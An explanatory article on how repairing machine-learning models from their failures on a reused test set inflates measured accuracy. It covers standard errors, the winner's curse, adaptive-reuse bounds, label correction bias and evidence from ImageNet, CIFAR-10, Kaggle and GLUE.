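# Overfitting a fixed test set when models are repaired from its failures

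## What is audit-driven repair, and what does a test score estimate?

Audit-driven repair is the practice of improving a machine-learning model by studying the cases it gets wrong and changing the model in response. In a typical round, a team runs the model on 500 labelled items (questions with known correct answers), and it fails 100, a score of 80%. Someone reads the failures and notices that many involve the same mistake, such as misreading dates or ignoring the second half of a long question. The team changes the model to correct that mistake and runs the same 500 items again. The model now fails 70, a score of 86%, and the team reports a gain of six points.

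The model may not do six points better on questions nobody has looked at. The 500 items helped shape the repair, so the second score does not estimate performance on new questions in quite the same way as the first.

### The repair loop

Teams rarely stop after one round of testing a model, diagnosing its failures, changing it and testing it again. Repeated rounds form a repair loop, which practitioners now learn as standard method. *Evals for AI Engineers* (Shankar and Husain, 2026) teaches an "Analyze-Measure-Improve" lifecycle and has a chapter on error analysis. Software can run the loop too. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that collects signals about each success and failure, looks for statistical patterns, writes down a testable hypothesis about the cause, and tests it before trying a repair.

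A repair, in this setting, is any change made in response to a diagnosed failure. Liu and colleagues rank repairs by how deep they go. The shallowest rewrite the prompt, the instructions a language model receives along with each question. Others add something to the software around the model, such as a search tool or a second call that combines several answers. Deeper repairs change the model's internal computation while it answers but leave alone its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The deepest is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. A prompt edit takes much less computation than fine-tuning, but a team that makes either one after reading test failures faces the same doubt about its new score.

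### What a score estimates

The team wants to know how the model will do on the questions it will meet next, not just on those 500 items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this precise by treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Population accuracy is the share of new questions from that population that the model would answer correctly. The team can observe only measured accuracy, which is the share the model answers correctly on one finite test set.

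Suppose the model is already fixed when someone draws the items. On each new item it then succeeds with a probability equal to its population accuracy, *p*, and the average over *n* such items has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured accuracy}] = p.$$

Any given test set may happen to be easy or hard for the model, but the score is unbiased if these differences average out over many possible sets. They do when the items come from the population of interest and the model does not depend on them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) states this result for a fixed classifier and a fresh dataset. Repairing the model from its failures on the test set breaks the second condition, because a repair can fit the quirks of those items as well as the model's real faults.

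Unbiased does not mean precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured and the population value. For right-or-wrong scoring with a measured accuracy *s*, Miller gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the first score in the example is compatible with a population accuracy from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Zhang and colleagues calculate that when the true error rate is near one half, a team needs about 10,000 items to be 95% sure that its estimate is within one percentage point of that rate.

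The formula also assumes that the items are independent draws, and often they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to miss several questions at once. For real models, Miller computed a standard error on DROP of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 with one that accounts for the grouping by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

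*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs, from data noise, which arises because the test could have contained other, equally good questions. Repeated runs on the same 500 items measure only prediction noise. A model that scores 80% five times in a row could still average 77% across other, equally good questions if these 500 happened to be easy for it.

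### One set, several jobs

Labelled data can do four different jobs in a repair loop:

- The **training set** holds the items from which the model's weights are learned.
- The **inspection set** holds the items whose failures people or programs read in order to design repairs.
- The **selection set** holds the items whose scores decide which repair the team keeps.
- The **confirmation set** plays no part in designing or choosing repairs, and the team opens it only for the final measurement.

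*Stop Burning Tokens* (Schäfer, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the software company Langfuse, describes a small example. The task was to sort research papers into subject categories from their titles and abstracts. A large model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote the prompt of a small one, GPT-5.4 nano. It read the small model's errors on 200 items, kept a new prompt only if accuracy rose on 100 others, and had no access to a final 300 until the loop was over. The small model's weights did not change, so there was no training set, but the other three jobs (finding errors, choosing prompts and final testing) each had their own set.

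The team in the opening example used the same 500 items for all three of those jobs. It read the failures on them, would have dropped the repair if the score had fallen, and reported that score as the result. Partial versions of this are common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known cases in which researchers choose a model and report its accuracy on the same labels, often because the official test labels are secret. The official example code for PyTorch, a standard programming library, measures accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model. The developers of the language model BERT restarted training several times on the smaller tasks of the GLUE benchmark and picked the run that did best on the development set. Those cases use the same data for selection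 and confirmation. A repair loop on a single test set also uses that data for inspection, and for training if the repair consists of fine-tuning on the failed items.

### Inflation and overstatement

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines two measures of the error that comes from reusing a test set. Inflation is a single system's measured accuracy on the reused set minus its accuracy on held-out items, which are items that had no influence on the repairs. Overstatement is the gain measured on the reused set minus the gain on the held-out items.

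Suppose the team in the example finds 600 more labelled items from the same source and runs the old and new models on them.

| | Reused 500 items | Held-out 600 items | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| After repair | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Gain | 6 points | 3 points | |

The overstatement is 6 − 3 = 3 points, which equals the final inflation minus the starting inflation, 4 − 1. The subtraction matters because the original model's score was already one point too high before the repairs, as the 500 items happened to suit it slightly. A team that looked only at the repaired model would see a four-point gap and wrongly attribute all of it to the repairs.

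In Schäfer's experiment, the best prompt scored 83% on the 100 items used to choose which prompts to keep and 80.2% on the 300 untouched items. The 2.8-point gap measures inflation. Calculating the overstatement would also require the starting prompt's score on both sets. The 83% score has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

Held-out measurements have the same weakness. Hu and Tang scored candidate repairs on 600 held-out items and still had a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points on each repair's effect. Even if the three-point overstatement in the table had come from a real run, it would be weak evidence on its own. Showing how large the overstatement usually is requires averaging over many runs.

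### Leakage, shift and adaptive reuse

A test score can mislead for at least three reasons, and people tend to call all of them overfitting.

Training leakage means that the model met the test items, or close copies of them, during training. Modern language models learn from huge crawls of the web, where researchers have published their test sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* points out that evaluators therefore neither know nor control what the model has already seen. Leakage can distort even a team's first score. It often distorts a measured gain less, since the old and new versions of a model may both have seen the same items.

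Distribution shift means that the test items come from a different population than the cases the model will be used on. Zhang and colleagues describe a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age and hormone levels, but it would have been useless in a clinic. Its test score may be a good estimate of accuracy on a mix of patients and students, rather than on the older men the test was meant for.

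Adaptive reuse means using a set again after its earlier results have influenced the system now under test. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe it as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set: each score informs the next design, so the later models are no longer independent of the items that grade them. The loop is especially tight when the practitioner gets item-level feedback, meaning a view of which items failed and what they contain, as opposed to a single number. The model need not have seen a test item in training, and the items can match deployment exactly; the score can drift upward all the same. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as test information that has "leaked to the modeler", which is a different thing from items leaking into the training data.)

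Only adaptive reuse is the subject here, but the three can occur together, and telling them apart takes care. A lower score on a new test set does not by itself show that the old set was overused. Accuracy dropped clearly on rebuilt versions of two famous image benchmarks, and Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of those drops to a shift between the old and new images. The clean way to check for adaptive reuse is to run both the repaired and unrepaired models on new items drawn from the same source as the originals.

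### Counting fixed and broken items

When a team runs the old and the new model on the same items, it can do better than compare two percentages. It can count which items changed. This is a paired comparison, and for the 500 reused items it might look like this:

| | Correct after repair | Wrong after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 385 | 15 (broken) | 400 |
| Wrong before | 45 (fixed) | 55 | 100 |
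| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The two versions agree on 440 of the 500 items, so the six-point gain comes entirely from the other 60. The repair fixed 45 of these and broke 15, for a net gain of 30 items. The standard error of the difference, computed from the paired results, is about 1.5 points. Treating the scores as results from separate tests would give 2.4 points, because that calculation ignores that both versions faced the same easy and hard questions.

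The counts also show how many items a repair fixed and how many it broke, which the percentages do not. A repair that fixed 90 items and broke 60 would produce the same six-point gain, but the change would be much more erratic. Its standard error would be back up to 2.4 points, and four times as many users would meet a new failure. Some of the changes in either table may not come from the repair, since a language model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaging several runs per question removes much of this variation. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart, by about 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

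A standard test for whether the gain could be luck uses only the items that changed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes it for self-improving systems. If the repair leaves population accuracy unchanged or lowers it, each changed item has at most a 50% chance of having been fixed rather than broken. The chance of 45 or more fixes among 60 changed items is then at most about 0.00007. On its face, this is very strong evidence that the repair works.

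But the coin-flip argument requires that the team chose the repair without looking at the items, as Sun and colleagues stress, and here someone had read all 100 failures first. The tiny probability rules out luck for a repair chosen independently of the items, but it doesn't show how much of this repair's six-point gain would carry over to new cases. In the invented example, results on 600 further items suggest that about half would. The same question applies to gains measured in real repair loops.

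## Why does repairing inspected failures raise the score more than the accuracy?

In the invented example, about half of the six-point gain did not carry over to new questions. Three effects can produce such a gap without any cheating. Some fixes work only on the items that prompted them. A team that tries several repairs tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. Every score used to choose the next repair also reveals a little about the answer key. These effects differ a lot in size and grow at different rates as the cycle of testing and repair continues.

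### Fixes that work only on the inspected items

Suppose the model in the 500-item example starts at 80% both on the test and on new questions, so its test score is not yet inflated. In each round, someone reads failures and changes the model until 20 more items pass. Five of those 20 belong to a pattern that recurs in new data, such as dates written with the day first. The other 15 pass for reasons specific to each item, such as a sentence added to the prompt that happens to mention the right company, or fine-tuning that stored the answer in the weights.

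Twenty items are 4% of the test, so measured accuracy rises by four points a round. The recurring pattern accounts for five items in 500, or 1%, so population accuracy rises by one point.

| After round | Items correct | Measured accuracy | Population accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 1 | 420 | 84% | 81% | 3 points |
| 2 | 440 | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
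| 3 | 460 | 92% | 83% | 9 points |

The team reports a gain of 12 points, and 9 of them are overstatement. More generally, if a team fixes *F* items in each of *R* rounds, and a share *g* of the fixes carries over to new cases, then

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{R\,F\,(1-g)}{n}.$$

Here that is 3 × 20 × 0.75 / 500, or 9%. The result depends on *g*, which the team can't measure from the test set because a general fix and a one-off fix both appear there as passes.

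The example assumes that repairs break nothing and that the rates stay constant. Suppose instead that each repair also breaks 1% of the previously correct answers, while the team still fixes 20 failures a round. After three rounds, the test score is about 89.5% and population accuracy is about 80.6%. The score overstates accuracy by about as much as in the original example, but there is almost no real gain.

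Assuming constant rates is probably too optimistic as well. A fault that causes 15 failures is easier to spot than one that causes two, so a team will usually find the widespread faults early and spend later rounds on rare ones. The example also assumes that a pattern found in five of 500 test items affects 1% of new questions. People notice a pattern partly because their sample happens to contain a lot of it, so the true rate will tend to be below 1%.

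Telling the repairer to think generally may not solve this. In the loops that Hu and Tang ran, a language model sees four failures, each with the wrong output and the correct answer, and is prompted to write a new instruction that helps "in general (not only on these examples)". One of the resulting instructions, for sorting questions by answer type, includes a special rule for questions such as "which novel?" and "what nickname?". That rule could be a real insight into the labelling scheme or a patch for a couple of questions the model had just seen, and telling which requires testing it on new questions.

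### Keeping the luckiest of several repairs

The winner's curse is the upward bias in a candidate's score when the candidate was chosen for scoring best. Even if a team writes four repairs without reading any failures, tests all four and keeps the best, that repair's score will be too high on average.

Hu and Tang derive the size of this bias for a loop that writes *K* candidate repairs, compares each with the current model on the same *n* items, and picks the one with the largest measured gain. They split the measured gain of candidate *k* into three parts:

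$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

The true gain Δ varies between candidates with standard deviation *s*. The error *c* is the same for every candidate because all of them are tested on the same items and compared with the same current model. The error η is specific to each candidate and comes from chance on those items. Its variance is *e*² = *v*/*n*, where *v* is the noise variance per item. Δ, *c* and η are independent and normally distributed, and *c* averages zero because the items are new to the loop.

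The derivation then goes like this:

1. The shared error moves all candidates equally, so it can't affect which one wins. What differs between them is true gain plus luck, which has standard deviation √(*s*² + *e*²). The best of *K* draws lies on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.
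2. Some of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. For normal variables the real share is *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), the fraction of the variance that comes from true differences.
3. The remaining share, *e*²/(*s*² + *e*²), is luck. Multiplying it by the lead gives the overstatement:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\Delta}_{\text{best}} - \Delta_{\text{best}}] = \kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad e^2 = \frac{v}{n}.$$

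Suppose there are four candidates with a true spread of 3 points (*s* = 0.03), and *v* is 0.08, which is within the range Hu and Tang measured for rewritten prompts. With 16 items, *e*² is 0.08/16 = 0.005, and the overstatement is 1.03 × 0.005/√(0.0009 + 0.005) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

| Items | Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 points | 1.2 points | 6.7 points |
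| 64 | 4.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 256 | 3.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

On 500 items, the overstatement would be only half a point. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four would raise it by about 70%, but it would still be under one point. If a team with several hundred items finds a nine-point gap, picking the best of a few candidates explains very little of it, and one-off fixes are a likelier cause. With only 16 items, picking the best candidate can easily explain more of the gap than one-off fixes do.

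Luck accounts for more of the winner's lead when the candidates are similar. If all four are equally good, *s* is zero and the entire lead is luck. This is nearly the case when a team polishes the wording of a prompt that is already good.

Selection can exaggerate the effect of even a single repair if the team keeps it only when the score rises. Suppose a repair really lowers accuracy by two points, and the standard error of the measured difference is also two points. The score will still rise about 16% of the time, and the team will keep the harmful repair. In those cases the measured gain averages about one point, which overstates the true change by three points.

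The formula describes one choice on fresh items, and its results can't simply be added up across rounds on a reused set. Once a lucky repair becomes the current model, later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may stop some bad repairs, but it may also protect a model that was selected partly by chance. They also note that candidates written after reading failures on the selection set can adapt to that set, which the formula leaves out. Their experiments measure the total gap.

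### Scores that shape the next model

Choosing among many models is not so dangerous if someone could have listed all of them before seeing any results. The argument, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point, has two parts. For one such model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on *n* items is off by more than ε to 2exp(−2ε²*n*). And the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). For *k* models this gives

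$$\Pr[\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon] \le 2k\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

For 500 items, this guarantees that a single model's score is within 6.1 points of its population accuracy. The margin is 9.1 points for 100 models at once and 11.4 for 10,000. For *k* models and *n* items, it grows in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*), so it increases very slowly as models are added. A team could test thousands of models from a list prepared in advance and still know roughly how good the best one is.

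A repair loop has no list of models fixed in advance, because each score informs the next design. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why the argument then fails. Each analysis may be reliable for any fixed set of earlier results, but in a loop those results come from the same data that the analysis uses.

The union bound can still be used if it covers every model that the loop might have built. Hardt and Recht arrange these possible models in a tree. A score on 500 items can take 501 values, from 0 correct to 500, so there are up to 501 possible second models, 501² possible third models, and so on. For a sequence of *k* models, the tree contains at most 501^*k*. The union bound applies because the tree is fixed before anyone sees the data, but with *n* test items the guaranteed margin of error is now of the order of √(*k*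 log *n*/*n*). For ten models on 500 items, the margin is 7.7 points if the team listed the models in advance and about 26 points if each model depended on the scores before it.

Blum and Hardt's boosting attack shows that errors of the order of √(*k*/*n*) can occur, so the bound isn't large merely because the proof is loose. For example, if a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, every method has a population accuracy of 50%. The attacker can't see the answers, but can submit answer sheets and learn their scores.

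1. The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets at random and submits them. The scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The best of them gets about 54%, which is the winner's curse again.
2. Where a sheet scored below half, the attacker flips every answer on it. A sheet with 48% becomes a sheet with 52%. The 100 sheets now average about 51.3%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority vote of the 100 sheets. On a typical question about 51.3 sheets are right, give or take 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

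The majority vote scores about 60% on this test and would score 50% on any other. (Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below 50% instead of flipping them, which leaves about 50 voters and a score of about 57%.) With 400 sheets instead of 100, the best single sheet rises only slightly, to 54.7%, while the vote reaches about 69%. All the random sheets could have been listed in advance. Only the majority vote depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score.

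Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final submission's public score was strongly biased, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as the competition site Kaggle did, made no difference. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels used for the public score. For 4,000 labels, this is about 1.6 percentage points.

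The √(*k*/*n*) figure is a worst case rather than a forecast, because nobody repairs a model by polling random answer sheets. It also applies specifically to yes-or-no questions. Feldman et al. (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the largest possible bias shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. Hardt and Recht point out that real models also tend to get the same items right, so a loop explores far fewer truly different models than the tree allows. A team that reads failures, however, sees much more than the attacker, who saw only scores.

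### What reading the failures adds

Dwork and colleagues offer a simple way to compare kinds of feedback, which is to count bits. If everything the team has learned from the test set fits into *b* bits, there are at most 2^*b* different things it could have learned, and so at most 2^*b* different models it could build next. The union bound over those models gives a margin that depends on *b*:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}.$$

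For a test with 500 items, the result is as follows.

| What the team has seen | Bits, at most | Guaranteed margin for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.1 points |
| One yes-or-no decision | 1 | 6.6 points |
| One score | 9 | 10 points |
| Ten scores | 90 | 26 points |
| One list of passes and failures | 500 | 59 points |

A score has 501 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. A list of passes and failures has one bit for each item, though it provides only about 360 bits of new information if the team already knows that about 80% pass. At one bit per item, the margin is 59 points, which is no guarantee. If the questions are yes-or-no, a single list reveals the entire answer key, so the problem isn't just an artefact of the proof. The model's answer is correct wherever it passed, and the opposite answer is correct everywhere else.

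Reading the failed items reveals even more, because the team also sees the questions and correct answers. If there are 100 failures, someone could add a lookup table of those questions and their answers to the software around the model. Measured accuracy would rise from 80% to 100%, but population accuracy would stay at 80%. No serious team would do this on purpose, but fine-tuning a large model on its failed items can have nearly the same effect.

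The count also explains why reading failures doesn't always inflate the score much. The risk depends on how much information about the test items gets into the model. A person can read 100 failures and then add one short sentence to the prompt. If that sentence takes *b* bits to write down, it selects one of at most 2^*b* possible models, however many failures the person read. Dwork and colleagues extend Occam's razor in this sense, since shorter results reveal less about the data and so make later analyses safer. But even a short prompt can hold enough information to fit the test. The loops of Hu and Tang called for instructions of under 120 words. Even at five bits a word, an instruction of that length could hold around 600 bits, more than one for each item in a 500-item test. If anything protects the team, it is that the sentences state general rules.

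### Correcting the answer key only where the model failed

So far the answer key has stayed the same, but someone who reads failures will soon find items where the model was right and the gold answer, the one the test counts as correct, was wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a complete human relabelling of the validation images of ImageNet, an image-classification test, to see where the wrong labels are. About 11% of all the images are mislabelled, compared with 28% of those that one standard classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in a group get wrong.

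As a team fixes the model's real mistakes, mislabeled items probably make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A repair that makes the model pass one of these items teaches it a wrong answer, which raises the score but may lower the model's true accuracy.

Correcting wrong labels is fine in itself, but correcting them only among the failures biases the score upward. Suppose the team checks the model's 100 failures on a 500-item test and finds 10 where the model was right and the key was wrong. Correcting the key raises the score from 80% to 82% without any change to the model. But the 400 passes, which nobody checks, may include 8 items where the model and the key gave the same wrong answer. Checking all 500 items would then have led to 402 correct answers, or 80.4%.

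In Guo's data, those unchecked cases account for roughly a third of the wrong labels. ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those failures have wrong labels, which is about 7% of the whole set. Since 11% of all labels are wrong, the other 4% or so must be on images that the classifier passed, where a team that checks only failures would never find them.

Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades and call it discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, and runs a third test only on the patients where the two disagree. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, warned against the practice in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests and gave an example with 220 patients. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The third test agrees with the new one in 8 of the 9 disagreements,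 so revising the results to match it raises agreement to 99.5%. But the new test's true accuracy, measured against the best available method on all 220 patients, is only 96.4%, because both tests were wrong on 7 of the 211 patients where they agreed.

Revision of this kind can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so the apparent result can only improve. The FDA points out that even revising by coin flip would improve it. Similarly, when an answer key is revised only where the model failed, the score will rise even if the person checking is careless or inclined to accept the model's answers. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

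The measured gain also depends on when the answer key was corrected. If the old model's 80% was scored with the old key and the new model was scored with the corrected one, the difference includes the effect of the corrections. Scoring both versions with the same key removes that effect, but the key may still be biased toward whichever version had its failures checked.

For an unbiased estimate, the FDA requires a trustworthy third test and at least a sample of the cases where the first two tests agreed. For a model's test set, that means having a reliable person check some of the passes as well as the failures, because checking only the failures can never lower the model's score. Ideally, the person doesn't see the model's answers. Checking passes is tedious because most will turn out to be fine. *RePOPE* (2025) went further and relabeled all of POPE, a test that asks whether a given object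 appears in an image, correcting wrong answers and removing ambiguous questions. Some models, including two versions of InternVL2.5, then dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

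## How much has repeated reuse inflated scores on large benchmarks?

The inflation that researchers have measured on benchmarks (public test sets on which many research groups compare their models) is small. It is usually under one percentage point on test sets of 10,000 items or more, and roughly one to three points on sets of 500 to 750. Researchers have published hundreds of results on a single set of 50,000 ImageNet images, and Feldman, Frostig and Hardt think tuning and trial runs have probably added thousands more measurements. Worst-case theory guarantees very little once earlier scores shape the next model, but if practice came close to the worst case, the best-known benchmarks would have stopped being useful long ago.

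### Rebuilding two famous test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Researchers had used both benchmarks heavily for almost ten years. The team took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran existing models on the old and new sets.

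Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, whereas chance would explain only about one point. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark and model | Original set | New set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (oldest method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
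| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

A single model's drop in accuracy could mean that tuning inflated the old score or that the new images are harder, and comparing many models can help distinguish the two. Later models went through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should have dropped the most. Their gains over earlier models would then be smaller on the new set than on the old one.

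Better models gained more accuracy on the new test images than on the old ones, the opposite of what overfitting to the old images would cause. Between the oldest CIFAR-10 method and the best model, accuracy rose by 12.8 points on the old images and by 22.4 on the new ones. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder and that overuse of the old ones was an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on the new ones.

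They also showed that the difficulty of a test set can easily change with how its images are selected. They had asked at least ten crowd workers per image whether it showed the object named in its label. When they chose new images that matched the original ImageNet images in the share of workers who said yes, accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they required at least 70% of workers to say yes, it fell by 3.2 points. When they took the ten images in each class with the most agreement, it rose by 2.1 points. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photos.

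In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop, which they put at 11.7 points, to the matching itself. The pool of candidate photos contained many unclear images. With only about ten workers per image, some of these got high agreement by luck and were matched with original images that really were clear. This is the winner's curse again, with images instead of models. When the team asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the mismatch, only about 3.6 points of the drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

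Those 3.6 points are a rough ceiling on the average inflation from reuse, and other differences between the old and new images may account for some or all of them. Comparing models can't settle this because, as Recht and colleagues point out, reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, leaving the rankings and the rate of progress intact. A small inflation that grew over time might also go unnoticed, because harder images tend to spread good models' scores further apart.

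### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Data from the competition site Kaggle avoids most of this difficulty. Kaggle divides each competition's test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission and can use it to improve the next one. Scores on the private part determine the final ranking and stay hidden until the competition ends. The gap between a submission's two scores is therefore a fairly direct estimate of inflation.

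Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, looking most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about two percentage points, and the gaps fell about equally on either side of zero, as they would by chance. Even the competition with the most submissions, 35,247, showed no large overfitting effect.

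The other five had bigger gaps, but each also had an unusual test set. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a simple random split. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. One had a public set of 90 items, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these five as evidence of overfitting through reuse. That is fair for the faulty split, but the results from small sets are still relevant to a team repairing a model on 90 items.

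Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score, because an average over all submissions includes many first attempts that the public scores had not yet influenced. The inflation seems to be real but small. In an insurance competition with nearly 25,000 submissions, the top group's public scores were too high by about one point. In most of the competitions the researchers examined closely, large gaps were more common than a random split would produce by chance, especially among the top submissions.

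Overfitting can be worse when a contestant deliberately tunes to the public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition with close to 2,000 participants on detecting the Higgs boson. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it fell to eighth place in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally still move in parallel, though a few competitions show large differences.

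### Choosing on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They compared tuning hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) on the test set with tuning them properly, without using the test set. The five benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a small artificial task), and three language tasks from GLUE. In the GLUE tasks, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

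Each run went as follows:

1. The researchers drew a training set at random from a pool of labelled items and split the unused items into two equal halves, a validation set and a test set.
2. They drew 30 hyperparameter configurations at random and trained a model with each.
3. They scored all 30 models on both halves.
4. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two winners on the test set.

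They did 30 such runs for each of eight model designs on each benchmark, training 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in total.

The two halves are the same size and come from the same pool, so they should estimate population accuracy equally well. The two winners should therefore be equally good on average, and any average advantage on the test set is inflation. The researchers checked this for CIFAR-10 by running the winners on the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues collected. The models chosen on the validation set scored 86.16% and those chosen on the test set scored 86.12%, so the advantage had disappeared.

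The table lists the benchmarks by the size of their test sets. The averages are over the eight model designs.

| Benchmark | Test items | Inflation, range over designs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.12 points |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 0.62 points |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.28 points |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.13 points |
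| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 1.80 points |

The average inflation amounts to a similar number of extra correct answers on each benchmark, about 13 on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 11 on each of the others. A dozen lucky answers add about two points to a score on 500 items but only about 0.1 points on 11,000.

The researchers also trained models directly on the test items, which raised accuracy to between 98.9% and 100%. Choosing hyperparameters on the test set produced less than a tenth of that gain. On CIFAR-10, both selection methods picked the same model in almost half the runs, so those runs had no inflation.

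In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the properly chosen model's score. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is mild, but the comparison is less reassuring for a team measuring a repair. The noise in their comparison includes the effect of drawing a new test set for each run, much of which cancels out when a team tests the old and new models on the same items. Averaging over many runs also reduces noise but doesn't remove inflation, because inflation always pushes the score up.

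### When rankings survive and when they don't

Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings. Only 2 of the 40 models moved up, each by one place, one on MRPC and the other on CoLA. They had trailed the models they overtook by 0.30 and 0.14 points respectively, well within the noise. The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts, so the differences between models changed little.

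The result was very different when the researchers tuned only one model at a time on the test set and left its rivals with settings chosen on the validation set. Eighteen of the 40 models then overtook at least one rival. On CIFAR-10, where the differences between models were large compared with the inflation, only one did.

A before-and-after test of a repair is more like this second case. The old model is usually scored before anyone has used the test set to improve it, and the repaired model is scored afterwards. Most of the inflation is then in the repaired model's score, so it adds to the measured gain. An extra point on every score would leave a leaderboard's ranking unchanged, but an extra point on the repaired model alone would account for half of a reported two-point gain.

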